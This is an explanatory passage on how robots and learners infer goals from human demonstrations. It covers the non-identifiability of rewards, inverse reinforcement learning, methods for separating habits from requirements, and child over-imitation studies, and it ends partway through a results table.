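Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that even a perfect record of someone's behaviour and a sensible description language would not be enough to infer what that person wants. They imagine a learner that already knows what a person would do in every situation. It tries to split this behaviour into a reward function, which represents what the person wants, and a *planner*, which turns wants into actions and includes all the person's biases and routines. Any reward function is compatible with the behaviour, because the planner might ignore it.

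Consider someone who always lays the fork before the spoon. Each row of the table explains that person's behaviour perfectly.

| What the person wants | How the person acts | Status of "fork first" |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing at all | Follows a fixed routine | A habit, like everything else |
| To do exactly what they do | Picks the most rewarding action each time | A requirement, like everything else |
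| To avoid everything they do | Picks the least rewarding action each time | Something the person dislikes |
| A well-set table | Plans sensibly but has routines | A habit, unlike "plate before bowl" |

The second row is over-specification taken to its limit, since every detail of the person's behaviour has become part of the goal.

Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces something. The shortest explanation of a person's behaviour produces that behaviour when its planner is run on its reward. A few more lines of code can then represent the behaviour as a fixed routine, or as a reward for doing exactly those things. In any reasonable programming language, the first three rows are therefore at most slightly longer than the shortest explanation. We can also reverse the reward in the sensible explanation and add a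 planner that reverses it back. This adds almost no length, and it describes a person who wants a badly set table and always fails to get one.

They also argue, without a proof, that the sensible explanation is much longer than the shortest one. It has to contain details of the person's biases that go beyond the behaviour itself, such as how far an irrelevant number affects what they will pay for chocolate. Penalising computing time as well as length doesn't help, because a fixed routine takes no longer to run than the behaviour it produces.

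The unproved step is the most open to attack. An explanation can be long and still be the shortest one that produces the behaviour, and this could be true of the sensible explanation if human brains combine wants with planning. The wrapping trick also works on physics, where it replaces the laws of nature with the single law that everything happens as it does, yet few people conclude that simplicity is useless in science. This reply holds only if the shortest program for a person's behaviour has a separate part for wants. Even then, only a few bits would separate the sensible explanation from the one that reverses both the wants and the planning. Both predict the same behaviour, so further observation could not widen the gap, and a robot meant to help has to act on one of them.

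Most work on inverse reinforcement learning avoids the problem by fixing the planner in advance. It assumes that people are noisily rational, which means they choose better actions more often. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that behaviour then determines the reward up to a potential, an adjustment based on a value assigned to each state that leaves the best behaviour unchanged. The reward is then far less ambiguous than if any reward could fit the behaviour. But a noisily rational person who didn't care about the order would lay the fork first about half the time. If someone always lays it first, the method must infer that they value that order, so the assumption that removes most of the ambiguity also makes the method treat habits as preferences.

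People may violate the assumption in other ways. There is evidence that they discount the future hyperbolically, which can make them change their minds as a reward gets closer. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, show that when agents discount non-exponentially, as hyperbolic discounters do, their behaviour usually reveals too little about the reward to identify the best policy.

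Another approach is to learn the planner from data. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, assume that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. That assumption alone can't identify the reward, because someone who perfectly maximises a reward behaves just like someone who perfectly minimises its opposite. They therefore also assume either that the person is close to optimal or that the learner knows the person's reward in some of the tasks. They tested both versions on simulated agents with biases such as overconfidence and short-sightedness. Learning the planner could work better than assuming the wrong bias, but replacing an exact planner with a neural network lost more accuracy than learning the bias gained.

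Only the second of these assumptions would help with the fork. Laying the fork first is no worse than laying it later, so it is optimal whether or not the person wants it first. But if the learner knows of other tasks where a person keeps to one order without caring about it, it can estimate how common such habits are and replace the 20% in the calculation above with a measured figure.

One could also look inside the agent. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker player, Alice, who calls with a strong hand. She might call because she estimates the odds from the cards and wants to win, or because she judges her opponent by his confident manner and wants to lose to him. If Alice were a program, reading it would show which explanation is right, provided that a variable with a name like "card estimate" represents what its name suggests, but a human brain has no such labels.

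Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people often agree about what someone else wants, so people must share assumptions beyond a preference for simplicity. For household tasks, such assumptions can be as modest as the one Röfer and colleagues make about steps with no object in common.

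## Finding out which features matter to the task

A preference for short specifications doesn't distinguish "plate before bowl" from "cup before napkin", so a learner needs other information to tell which one the task requires. It can look for that information in the differences between demonstrations, or get it from people, who can give instructions, explain their preferences or answer questions.

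### What varies and what stays the same

If a feature differs between successful demonstrations, the task probably doesn't depend on it. Billard and colleagues applied this idea in their experiments with coloured boxes. Their program weighted each feature in proportion to the share of the demonstrator's movements that had its most common value. Suppose a demonstrator makes five moves with three boxes, always towards the right and with the right hand, and moves no box more than twice. The shares are 1 for the direction, 1 for the hand and 0.4 for the box. If these are the only features, the direction and the hand each get 42% of the weight and the box gets 17%. The hand gets as much weight as the direction even if the demonstrator used the right hand only because they are right-handed.

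A feature can also matter at one point in a task and not at another. In *On Learning, Representing and Generalizing a Task in a Humanoid Robot*, Calinon, Guenter and Billard guided a robot's arms through tasks by hand and estimated how much each variable differed across demonstrations at each moment. In their basketball example, the ball starts in a different place each time but the basket stays put. Across demonstrations, the hand's position relative to the ball is nearly the same when it grasps the ball, and its position in the room is nearly the same when it drops the ball. The robot can therefore learn to follow the ball first and the basket later, without anyone dividing the task into phases.

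The usual way to score a new performance is to divide each departure from the average by the normal spread:

$$J = \sum_i \left(\frac{x_i - \bar{x}_i}{\sigma_i}\right)^2$$

Here $x_i$ is the value of feature $i$ in the robot's performance, and $\bar{x}_i$ and $\sigma_i$ are its mean and standard deviation in the demonstrations. Roboticists call this inverse-variance weighting because it multiplies each squared deviation by $1/\sigma_i^2$. Fuller versions also account for correlations between features.

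In an invented example, a demonstrator carries a cup past a lamp and puts it on a saucer. Out of habit, the demonstrator always passes about 20 cm to the left of the lamp.

| Feature | Spread in the demonstrations | What the robot does differently | Penalty | Does it matter? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Height of the hand on the way | 8 cm | Lifts the cup 16 cm higher | 4 | No |
| Where the cup lands | 1 cm | Misses the saucer's centre by 5 cm | 25 | Yes |
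| Side of the lamp | 2 cm | Passes 20 cm to the right, 40 cm from the usual line | 400 | No |

The score handles the height and the saucer sensibly, but it penalizes passing the lamp on the other side 16 times as much as missing the saucer. More demonstrations from the same person would only make the estimate of the 2 cm spread more precise.

A single exception has a large effect. If the demonstrator passes on the right in one of five recordings, the spread grows to about 16 cm and the penalty for passing on the right falls from 400 to about 4. But the average path now runs only 12 cm from the lamp, and if the trips were split evenly between the two sides, the average path would run straight into the lamp. Angelov and colleagues warn about this kind of averaging and suggest grouping similar trajectories instead of merging them.

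Variation can mislead in the other direction too, because people don't always control everything they care about. Merker, Walker and Bobu, in *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), describe someone who shows a robot how to carry coffee across a cluttered table. The demonstrator concentrates on keeping the cup upright and passes a laptop at various distances, even though keeping clear of it is important. A learner that judges importance by variance will conclude that the distance is irrelevant.

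### The price of varied demonstrations

One remedy for a constant habit is to record many people, or to ask one person to vary what doesn't matter. But people who train robot policies often have a reason to keep demonstrations consistent. When two operators respond differently to the same camera image, the policy has to learn both responses, which takes more data.

In *Is Diversity All You Need for Scalable Robotic Manipulation?*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured some of the difficulty that variation between demonstrations adds to training. They used AgiBot World, a collection of over a million recordings that skilled operators made with one model of robot under standard procedures. They distinguish differences in path, such as approaching an object from the left or the right, from differences in speed along the same path. They think a policy should learn the differences in path because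 these show useful alternatives, while the differences in speed mostly make training harder.

To even out the speeds, they trained a network to predict from the camera images how far the arm would typically move in a fixed number of steps. Suppose the policy learns to predict 30 steps at a time, and the network predicts 8 cm of movement. If a slow operator took 40 steps to cover that distance, the program compresses those 40 steps into 30. If a fast operator took 20, it stretches them to 30. The program may use between half and one and a half times the normal number of steps, which limits the damage from a bad prediction. This method aims for the operators' typical pace, unlike the retiming methods that make robots faster.

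Shi and colleagues rejected two simpler corrections. Moving at one constant speed would ruin tasks such as pouring, which need pauses. Giving every recording the same total duration would still leave differences between its parts. It would also be wrong when the starting positions require longer or shorter trips.

The method was tested on wiping a table, folding shorts, pouring water and making a sandwich. Each task was scored from 0 to 1, with partial credit. The policy was trained first on a tenth of AgiBot World and then on recordings of the four tasks.

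| Where they evened out the speeds | Average score |
|---|---|
| Nowhere | 0.46 |
| First stage only | 0.49 |
| Second stage only | 0.50 |
| Both stages | 0.53 |

The total gain of 15% was about the same as the gain from using 2.5 times as much data in the first stage. Pouring improved most, from 0.20 to 0.32. In a separate test on two of the tasks, a policy trained on 60 evened-out demonstrations beat one trained on 120 ordinary ones.

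These results are good evidence that differences in speed make a policy harder to train. The experiments changed only the speeds, so the benefit of keeping different paths is supported by an argument but wasn't tested. Shi and colleagues note that their method doesn't suit tasks such as table tennis, where the speed matters, and that it doesn't remove other harmful differences, including meaningless pauses.

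Differences in the operators' speeds are evidence that the task doesn't require one particular speed. Suppose their speeds have a spread of 5 cm/s. Under inverse-variance weighting, the penalty for moving 10 cm/s faster than average is 4 points. If someone evens out the recordings until the spread is 1 cm/s, the penalty rises to 100. The evened-out recordings are safe for training a policy, because that training doesn't penalize other speeds. But anyone who wants to infer a goal should work from the originals, and should know whether the operators were told to work alike. If they were told to "always approach from the left", for example, the data wouldn't show that approaching from the right works too.

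### Comparing people and changing scenes

Variety between people is more useful if the learner knows who gave which demonstration. Ovinnikov, Bykovets and Buhmann (2024), in *Learning Causally Invariant Reward Functions from Diverse Demonstrations*, look for one reward that suits each expert separately. They treat the experts' personal preferences as interventions, or changes to one part of the process that produces the trajectories while the task stays the same. Personal preferences should then vary from expert to expert, but whatever makes behaviour good at the task should hold for all of them.

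Their learner describes trajectories with features that a neural network computes, and gives each feature a weight in the reward. For each expert $e$, it adds the penalty

$$D_e = \left\| \bar{\varphi}_e - \bar{\varphi}_{\text{model}} \right\|^2,$$

where $\bar{\varphi}_e$ is the average of the features in that expert's demonstrations, and $\bar{\varphi}_{\text{model}}$ is the average that the learned reward predicts. The penalty changes the features themselves, so the network can reduce it by dropping a feature on which the experts disagree.

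Suppose one hospital porter makes nine trips through the left corridor, and another makes one trip through the right corridor, which is just as long. A learner that pools the trips will predict that 90% of trips go left, and will explain this by giving the left corridor about 2.2 (the natural logarithm of 9) extra points of reward. A penalty can be computed for each porter by squaring the difference between the predicted share of left trips and that porter's actual share, which is 1 for the first porter and 0 for the second. With a prediction of 0.9, the two penalties add up to $0.1^2 + 0.9^2 = 0.82$. Predicting 0.5 lowers the total only to 0.5. If the network stops recording which corridor a porter used, the penalty disappears, and the nine left trips no longer outweigh the one right trip.

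As in multi-task constraint learning, a habit that appears in all the demonstrations remains in the learned goal. The experts must also agree on the task, because if one porter is careless about a real rule, the penalty will apply to that rule as if it were a personal preference. Ovinnikov and colleagues therefore assume that all the experts perform nearly optimally on the same task.

In their clearest test, three groups of simulated experts crossed a grid by different routes, and one group supplied more than three quarters of the trajectories. The ordinary method produced a reward that partly failed to guide an agent to the goal. With the penalty, the reward took the different routes into account and looked more usable if an obstacle blocked one of them. The researchers compared the reward maps by eye and did not add an obstacle to test this.

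They also learned rewards for five simulated walking and running robots, then changed the robots' physics and trained new policies on those rewards. When they varied body mass, the penalty improved performance over a wide range of changes on three robots and did no harm on the other two. These results provide little evidence about habits, though, because the demonstrations varied due to random disturbances to the actions of trained programs, which don't resemble one person always going left and another always going right. The researchers also chose the best penalty strengths separately for each robot.

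A learner can create the variation itself, without a second expert, by changing one thing and checking whether the verdict changes. Angelov and colleagues did this with the robot that carries a pepper shaker across a table. For each of the three roles, "careful", "normal" and "aggressive", the demonstrators recorded ten paths in each of 20 scenes, including some paths that deliberately broke the role's rules. A neural network learned to use a picture of the table and the shape of a path to predict whether the path was acceptable for that role.

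The test adds one object to the scene and changes nothing else. If the network accepts fewer paths after a glass is added, glasses matter to that role. Plates don't matter if adding one makes no difference. One can also keep the scene and change the role. Angelov, Hristov and Ramamoorthy (2020), in *From Demonstrations to Task-Space Specifications*, extended the method to find how close a path can come to an object and still be acceptable. A planner can use the resulting rule on tables it hasn't seen.

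One could test a habit in the same way, by moving the path from the left of the lamp to the right while keeping its start, end and clearance the same. But it matters who judges the new path. Angelov and colleagues explain that running such tests on people was impractical, so they ran them on the trained network and assumed that it had captured the people's judgements. Their method recognised which role a demonstrator was playing in 99% of cases, which suggests that it had captured the differences between the roles. There would be no such evidence for a habit that nobody broke. If every acceptable example goes left and nobody has labelled a path on the right, the network's output for a path on the right shows how it generalises rather than what the demonstrator would say.

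### Telling the learner what to ignore

Language can supply what the recordings lack, because someone who says "stay away from the laptop" has named a feature that matters and has implied that others don't. In Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues (2025), in *Masked IRL*, the learner uses that implication (IRL stands for inverse reinforcement learning). A robot arm hands over a mug of coffee near a table, a laptop and a person. Nineteen numbers describe the positions and rotations of the robot's hand, the objects and the person. The learner receives demonstrations, each with an instruction, and trains a single reward network that takes the instruction as an input. The method has three steps:

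1. **Clarify the instruction.** People often leave words out, as in "stay away". A language model receives this instruction, a description of the scene, the demonstration, and the shortest path between the same two points. It looks for an instruction that explains why the two paths differ. If the demonstration bends away from the laptop, the answer might be "stay away from the laptop". If several answers are possible, the model gives them all.
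2. **Mark the relevant features.** A language model reads the clarified instruction and marks each of the 19 numbers with 1 if it matters and 0 if it doesn't. This list of marks is the mask.
3. **Train the reward.** The program adds random noise to one irrelevant number at a time and penalises any change in the reward.

The penalty in the third step is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{mask}} = \mathbb{E}\sum_{s}\sum_{j}(1-m_j)\,\bigl|\,r(s^{(j)} \mid \ell) - r(s \mid \ell)\,\bigr|,$$

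where $m_j$ is the mark for number $j$, $r(s \mid \ell)$ is the reward for state $s$ under instruction $\ell$, and $s^{(j)}$ is the same state with noise in number $j$. The noise lies between 0 and 1. If the reward simply multiplied number $j$ by a weight $w_j$, the average penalty per state would therefore be $|w_j|/2$ when the mask marks that number as irrelevant, and zero otherwise. A simplicity prior charges for every feature. This penalty charges only for those that the language model has ruled out, so it can lower the weight of an incidental feature without also lowering the weight of a required one.

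Hwang and colleagues tested Masked IRL with simulated people who could like, dislike or ignore five features, such as closeness to the laptop and the angle of the mug, giving 242 different sets of preferences. The main measure was how often the learned reward ranked the better of two trajectories higher. Masked IRL did up to 15% better than a method that used the instruction only as an input, and that method needed 4.7 times as many demonstrations on average to match it. On a real robot, with 1,200 demonstrations from two experts, the gap between the chosen trajectories and the best available ones was 45% smaller with Masked IRL than with the simpler method.

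The masks were often wrong. The table shows their precision (the share of marked features that were relevant) and recall (the share of relevant features that the language model marked).

| Instruction | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Clear from the start | 0.79 | 1.00 |
| Ambiguous | 0.53 | 0.91 |
| Ambiguous, then clarified | 0.71 | 0.88 |

If too many features are marked as relevant, the reward can still depend on coincidences and habits. If too few are marked, the penalty trains the reward to ignore something the person wanted. Clarifying the instruction considerably reduced the first error but slightly increased the second. The clarified instructions included the right one in 76% of cases.

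The damage from mask errors depends on how strictly the learner applies the mask. When the researchers set every unmarked number to zero instead of penalising its influence, the reward network received no information about those numbers. That version worked well with perfect masks but poorly with the language model's masks, especially as the number of demonstrations grew. With the penalty, the network can still learn from the demonstrations to use a number that the mask wrongly ruled out. Even so, perfect masks increased the improvement on the real robot from 45% to 59%.

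Even with a perfect mask, the robot could still learn some habits. To stay away from the laptop, it needs to know where its hand and the laptop are, so the mask has to keep those positions. "Always pass to the left of the laptop" depends on the same positions, so the penalty can't remove it. The clarifying step could also turn a habit into a requirement. If someone says "stay away" while thinking of the laptop, but also habitually detours around a chair, the comparison with the shortest path could lead the language model to add "stay away from the chair". The experiments don't show how often this would happen, because the simulated people had preferences but no habits.

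A person can also say why one performance is better than another. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) presents ReCouPLe, a method that learns from comparisons such as "I prefer this one because the cube is larger". In the main test, a robot has to handle the larger of two cubes. The larger cube always has the same colour within a task, so a learner trained only on the preferences could learn to choose by colour.

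ReCouPLe represents each trajectory as a list of numbers, $\phi$, and the reason as another list of the same length, $\psi$. It splits the trajectory's list into a part that points in the direction of the reason and a remainder:

$$\phi_{\parallel} = \frac{\phi \cdot \psi}{\|\psi\|^2}\,\psi, \qquad \phi_{\perp} = \phi - \phi_{\parallel}$$

Each part contributes to the reward, but training requires the part along the reason to explain the preference by itself. The stricter version of the method also penalises any difference between the rewards the two trajectories get from the remainder. If colour ends up in the remainder, it can't raise the reward for one cube over the other. The remainder can still contain what the two trajectories have in common, such as the robot picking something up.

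The researchers tested the learners by swapping the colours. With two training tasks, a learner given no reasons chose correctly in 60% of comparisons for picking up the cube, compared with 62% for one trained on the reasons as an extra signal and 82% for ReCouPLe. The gap was wider with camera images as input. ReCouPLe was right 71% of the time, while the learner given no reasons was right only 17% of the time, which means that it usually followed the colour.

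The advantage shrank when the training was more varied. With four tasks and no camera images, the learner without reasons averaged 86% after the swap, compared with 88% for ReCouPLe. The larger cube was red in two of these tasks and blue in the other two, so the data already contained evidence that colour didn't matter. Reasons are most useful when the demonstrations or comparisons lack such evidence.

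People wouldn't have to explain every choice. ReCouPLe still reached 78% on the picking task when only a quarter of the comparisons came with reasons. But in these experiments a program, not people, generated the preferences, and the reasons it gave were always correct. Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues acknowledge that real reasons may be unreliable or costly to collect. Someone with a strong habit might give the reason "because it goes round the left", and the method would then build the habit into the reward more firmly than it would have without the reason.

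### What to ask, and when

A robot can ask about a feature directly instead of waiting for an explanation. In Merker and colleagues' method, the robot chooses what to ask by measuring how much each feature varies across a set of demonstrations. It compares the results with simulations of agents that care about the feature and agents that ignore it, because a spread of 5 cm may be large for one feature and normal for another. A language model removes features that are unlikely to matter, such as the distance to an apple. The robot then names the feature it is unsure how to handle, such as the distance to the laptop, and asks for more demonstrations with that feature in mind.

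The learner also weights the demonstrations differently for each feature. It relies mainly on the new demonstrations for the distance to the laptop, because the person was paying attention to the laptop when giving them, and mainly on the original ones for the other features.

Twelve people tried this with a real robot arm. Each gave demonstrations under three conditions: with no guidance, after watching the robot perform what it had learned so far, and after hearing which feature it was unsure of. The table gives the change in the quality of the trajectories that the learned reward selected, where 1 is the difference between the worst and best available trajectories.

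| Before the new demonstrations | Change in quality | Workload (0 to 100) | People who preferred it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | −0.018 | 28.1 | 2 |
| Watching the robot | −0.016 | 28.3 | 5 |
| Hearing which feature was unclear | +0.021 | 25.6 | 5 |

Only naming the feature improved the reward. That difference was statistically significant, but the differences in workload and preference were not. The gain was small, about 2% of the range, and it depended on the change in trust. When the learner treated all demonstrations alike, the result after naming the feature was −0.017, no better than in the other conditions. When it applied the change in trust in all three conditions, the remaining differences were not significant. People did demonstrate differently after hearing the name, letting the other features vary more, but much of the measured benefit came from telling the learner what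 people had been paying attention to.

The study was also easier than real use because the robot always named the right feature and the participants had heard beforehand that all four features mattered. It therefore tested whether a question helps people show a preference they have, but not whether the robot can find out that they have none.

A more basic limitation of this way of choosing questions is that it misses incidental habits when they are very consistent, because it treats a small spread as a sign that the demonstrator cares. In the example with the cup, the robot might ask about the height of the hand, which varies by 8 cm, but not about the side of the lamp, which varies by 2 cm.

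The methods differ in how much work they require from people, and in what happens to a habit that the demonstrator never breaks.

| Method | What people have to provide | What happens to an unbroken habit |
|---|---|---|
| Weighting by inverse variance | Several demonstrations in varied situations | It gets a high weight |
| Rewards that hold across experts | Demonstrations from several people, sorted by person | It goes only if other people don't share it |
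| Tests on a trained model | Acceptable and unacceptable paths, with labels | It goes only if a labelled path shows that breaking it is fine |
| Masked IRL | Demonstrations with instructions | It goes if it involves only features that the mask rules out |
| ReCouPLe | Comparisons, at least some with reasons | It goes if the alternatives break it and the reasons don't mention it |
| Questions about features that vary | Demonstrations, then a few more about a named feature | It stays, because the robot doesn't ask about it |

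An instruction takes a few seconds to give, while a deliberately bad demonstration takes as long as a good one. Recording several experts takes the most work, but the experts don't need to know which of their habits are incidental. Explaining a preference requires some of that self-knowledge. Masked IRL spares people this effort by using a language model's common sense about what usually matters, much as TaPeR uses shared objects to infer which steps depend on each other. That common sense is least reliable for preferences peculiar to one person.

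A robot could also ask about the features that never vary, but there may be a lot of them. The dinner table has 25 pairs of pieces that can go down in either order, and few people would want to answer a question about each pair. Most of the answers wouldn't change what the robot does. If it has some independent measure of a good performance, such as the time taken, it could ask only the questions whose answers would matter. Before acting, it would plan once with all the apparent requirements, then again without each uncertain one in turn, and ask about a requirement only if dropping it made the plan much better.

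In the example with the sideboard, the robot would have no reason to ask while going around the left side of the table was still quicker. Once the sideboard was in the way, it could ask whether it may go around the right side, and a yes would save 45 points.

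## When the odd detail is deliberate

A robot that has only recordings can't ask the demonstrator which steps matter. It could drop every step that has no visible purpose, but the demonstrator may have meant some of them. A nurse flicks a syringe before an injection to bring air bubbles to the top, an effect that an observer may miss. Clinking glasses does nothing for the drink, but it is part of the toast by convention, much as a software project has rules for how to write its code. A learned goal that leaves out steps like these is too loose.

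People face the same choice whenever they learn by watching, and psychologists have studied what they keep and what they drop.

### Steps that children copy and chimpanzees skip

*'Over-imitation'* (Hoehl, Keupp and colleagues, 2019) reviews 54 studies of over-imitation, the copying of visibly useless steps, and traces the research to a 2005 experiment by Horner and Whiten. They showed young chimpanzees and children aged three and four how to get a treat out of a puzzle box, using both useful and useless steps. When the box was opaque, both species tended to copy everything, which was sensible because they couldn't see what each step did. When the box was transparent, the chimpanzees left out the useless steps but the children kept copying them. Bonobos and orangutans also leave out useless steps, according to *Evidence for a dual-process account of over-imitation* (2021).

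In *The hidden structure of overimitation*, Lyons, Young and Keil (2007) tried hard to stop children from over-imitating. They first trained 63 children aged three to five to spot unnecessary steps in opening familiar containers. For example, the experimenter would tap a jar with a feather, unscrew the lid and take out a toy dinosaur, then praise the children for saying that the feather was unnecessary. The experimenter then took a toy turtle out of an unfamiliar, mostly transparent object, again with a useless step, told the child to get the turtle out however they liked, and left the room.

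The children copied the useless steps anyway. Their odds of using the useless mechanism were between 5 and 147 times those of children who had to work out the object by themselves, depending on the object. They kept copying when the study was supposedly over and a hurried experimenter asked them to check whether the turtles were back in place. Use of the useless mechanism fell significantly on only one of the three objects, and it was still well above the level of children who had seen no demonstration.

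Another 29 children heard a direct warning not to do anything "silly and extra", and the warning made no significant difference. But with so few children, a moderate effect could have gone undetected.

The children copied the adult's steps more faithfully than the way the adult performed them. In one demonstration, the adult turned a wire cage by an awkward handle on top, though turning the cage did nothing to free the turtle. Of the children who copied this step, 78% found an easier way to turn the cage.

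Even infants seemed to copy selectively in a well-known study by Gergely, Bekkering and Király (2002). An adult operated a device by touching it with her head. The 14-month-olds tended to copy the head touch if her hands had been free, but less so if she had been holding something. The explanation was that infants look for a reason behind an odd action. Busy hands would explain the head touch, but if her hands were free, she must have chosen it on purpose.

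This finding has not held up well. In *Rethinking 'Rational Imitation' in 14-Month-Old Infants*, Beisert, Zmyj and colleagues (2012) changed how noticeable other things in the scene were and got the opposite of what the explanation predicts. They suggest that the infants had simply been distracted in one condition. *Imitation in Chinese Preschool Children* (2020) describes an experiment in which 14-month-olds copied the head touch more often if the adult had communicated with them, so infants' choices may depend partly on whether someone seems to be teaching. Whether or not infants reason about busy hands, a learner should put less weight on an odd detail if circumstances forced it on the demonstrator.

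### Why children might do it

Lyons and colleagues argue that children mistake the useless steps for necessary ones because they automatically assume that whatever an adult does on purpose to an unfamiliar object is part of how the object works. This would be an efficient way to learn when many devices have hidden workings, and it would explain why praise and warnings had so little effect.

Their best evidence comes from an object in two parts. The adult performed the useless step on one part and then got the turtle out of the other. The odds of copying were 5.3 times as high when a connector joined the parts as when a gap separated them. With the gap, the children used the useless part about as often as children who had seen no demonstration. A child copying for fun or to please the adult would have had no reason to care about the connector.

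Some children copy steps that they consider pointless. In *The Social Modulation of Imitation Fidelity in School-Age Children*, Marsh, Ropar and Hamilton (2014) asked 94 children aged five to eight to do simple tasks as quickly as possible, such as taking a toy duck out of a box. An adult had first shown them how, adding useless steps such as tapping the lid twice. Sixty-two percent of the children copied at least one useless step, and older children copied more. Children who copied a step also rated it as sillier than those who left it out did.

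Perhaps children copy useless steps because they want to be like the demonstrator or to be liked. Hoehl and colleagues describe an experiment by Nielsen and Blank (2011) in which two adults each opened a container, but only one added useless steps. One adult then left, and the other handed the container to the child. Children performed the useless steps when the adult who had shown them stayed, but not when that adult left. They had just seen someone succeed without those steps, so they can hardly have thought them necessary. The wish to please is a weaker explanation for the results of *Social Learning in the Real-World* (2016), where children and adults copied a stranger's useless steps without knowing they were in an experiment.

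Keupp, Behne and Rakoczy (2013), in *Why do children overimitate?*, argue that children see the useless step as a rule of the activity. A footballer could move the ball into the goal more easily by hand, but then it wouldn't be football. The researchers reasoned that a child who only wants to be like the demonstrator has no reason to mind when a third person leaves the step out. A child with a mistaken belief about the mechanism should stop minding once that person succeeds without it. Only a child who thinks there is a rule should still object.

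The researchers tested 48 three-year-olds and 47 five-year-olds with three games. In one, an adult turned a clock hand on a separate box, which had no effect, and then released a marble that rang a bell. For some children, the adult called this "ringing the bells". For others, she first showed that the bell could ring and then called the whole sequence by an invented name, "daxing", so that it looked like an activity with its own method. Then a puppet played the game twice, once with the useless step and once without.

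The children objected in 29% of the trials where the puppet left out the step, and about half of the children objected at least once. They hardly ever objected when the puppet included it. Most objections were phrased as rules, such as telling the puppet it "must" do it differently. Some came after the bell had already rung, and these were more common when the game had its own name. The five-year-olds also tended to say that leaving out the step was wrong, while the three-year-olds' answers showed no clear pattern.

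Objecting to the puppet is the human counterpart of over-specification. Copying the useless step only wastes a second, whereas a child who objects rejects a performance that rang the bell just as well. Some children objected even when the adult had named only the result. Keupp and colleagues suggest that children may infer rules too quickly and see some where there are none.

In these games the useless part was not connected to the rest, yet every child copied the useless step at least once. This seems to contradict the experiment with the connector. Hoehl and colleagues point out that Lyons and colleagues left the children alone and told them to avoid silly extras, while the studies that found copying even when the parts were not connected put more social pressure on the children. They conclude that beliefs about the mechanism and social motives both contribute to copying, and that how much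 each contributes depends on the situation.

Whether children copy useless steps also depends on what they already know. In a study by Schleihauf and colleagues (2018), children who first saw the efficient way to get a reward performed none of the useless steps. When a second adult then demonstrated those steps, a few children copied some of them, but the group as a whole performed them no more than children who had seen no demonstration.

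### When the movement is the goal

Schachner and Carey (2013), in *Reasoning about 'irrational' actions*, asked how people make sense of movements that reach no place and move no object, such as a dancer sliding left, sliding right and jumping. They propose that observers first look for an external goal, such as reaching an object. If the movement is clearly intentional but a poor way to achieve any such goal, observers conclude that the person simply wanted to make that movement.

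In their first experiment, adults watched an animated character called Tim jump and slide from side to side. For 26 of them, the scene contained coloured balls and boxes, and the same movements sorted the balls by colour. All 26 said that Tim meant to sort the balls. The other 102 saw Tim move in an empty space, and 49% of them said that he meant only to make the movements.

People who gave different answers also expected different things next. Of those who took the movement as the goal, 84% expected the left-right pattern to continue. Of those who saw the same empty scene but guessed at an outside goal, 58% did, which was no better than chance. With the balls and boxes, nearly everyone expected Tim to break the pattern to put the last ball in the right box.

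Two further experiments tested intention and inefficiency separately. When Tim was asleep and a machine pushed him along the same path, none of the 30 viewers thought the movement was his goal. None of the 30 who watched him hop straight towards a box while holding a star thought so either. When he hopped towards the box and back again, 10 of 30 did, although the hops were the same and the box was still there. The viewers were adults watching cartoons, so the experiments show how people can reason about odd movements, not how a child reasons about a puzzle box. But if children reason this way, they over-imitate because they have concluded that the movement was part of what the adult wanted to achieve, not because they misunderstand the mechanism.

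Any movement could be someone's goal, so each particular movement starts with a very low probability of being one. An ordinary goal is therefore the more probable explanation whenever it explains the behaviour well. When it explains the behaviour badly, it can be reasonable to infer that the movement itself was the goal, because that explanation predicts exactly what the demonstrator did.

To see how much the oddness matters, suppose that any given detail of a table setting has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being part of the goal, and that people always include a detail they want.

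| Detail seen once | Chance of seeing it if nobody wants it | Odds that it is part of the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Fork before spoon | 1 in 2 | about 500 to 1 against |
| Two taps on the table, if people almost never tap idly | 1 in 10,000 | about 10 to 1 in favour |
| Two taps on the table, if some people have this habit | 1 in 500 | about 2 to 1 against |

We learn almost nothing from seeing the fork come first in a single demonstration, since some piece of cutlery had to. The taps took effort that the demonstrator could have saved, so they need an explanation, but the last row shows that habit can explain them. To judge an odd movement, a learner has to know how often people make such movements for no reason.

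### What changes when someone is teaching

In *Children's imitation of causal action sequences* (2011), Buchsbaum, Gopnik and colleagues worked out how a rational learner should decide how much of a sequence to copy, then tested whether children reach similar conclusions. An adult performed three actions on a toy, such as squishing, pulling and shaking it, and the toy either played music or didn't. The learner has to infer whether all three actions are needed to make the music play, or only the last two, or only the last.

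In their model, each candidate sequence $a$ has a prior probability of causing the music:

$$p_a = \frac{1}{1 + \frac{1-p}{p}\, e^{-\beta(|a|-2)}}$$

Here $|a|$ is the number of actions in the sequence. A low $p$ represents the belief that few sequences will work, and a high $\beta$ represents the belief that adults don't add pointless steps. The values $p = 0.1$ and $\beta = 1.4$ fitted the children's behaviour best. They give a three-action sequence a prior probability of 0.31, a two-action sequence 0.10 and a single action 0.03.

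Suppose the adult tries three different first actions, each followed by the same two, and the toy plays every time. It doesn't play when the sequence ends in the last action but lacks the one before it. Either the last two actions are enough, which has a prior probability of 0.10, or they aren't and all three three-action sequences work. The probability of that is $0.90 \times 0.31^3$, or about 0.027. The odds are therefore nearly 4 to 1 that the first action is unnecessary. If the adult had used the same first action each time, only one three-action sequence would have to work, and the odds would be nearly 3 to 1 that the last two actions are not enough.

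This calculation assumes that the adult picks actions without knowing what will happen. Buchsbaum and colleagues assume that a teacher who knows how the toy works picks demonstrations that tend to make the learner believe the truth. If the last two actions were enough, a good teacher would probably have shown only those. A teacher who always performs three must have a reason, so the learner should think it more likely that the first action is needed.

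The test included 27 preschool children in each of four groups. In three groups, an adult claimed not to know how a toy worked and tried things out. In the fourth, she said she was going to show how it worked.

| What the children saw | Copied all three actions | Only the last two | Only the last one | Did something else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same three actions work each time | 20 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
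| First action varies, last two stay the same | 10 | 7 | 0 | 10 |
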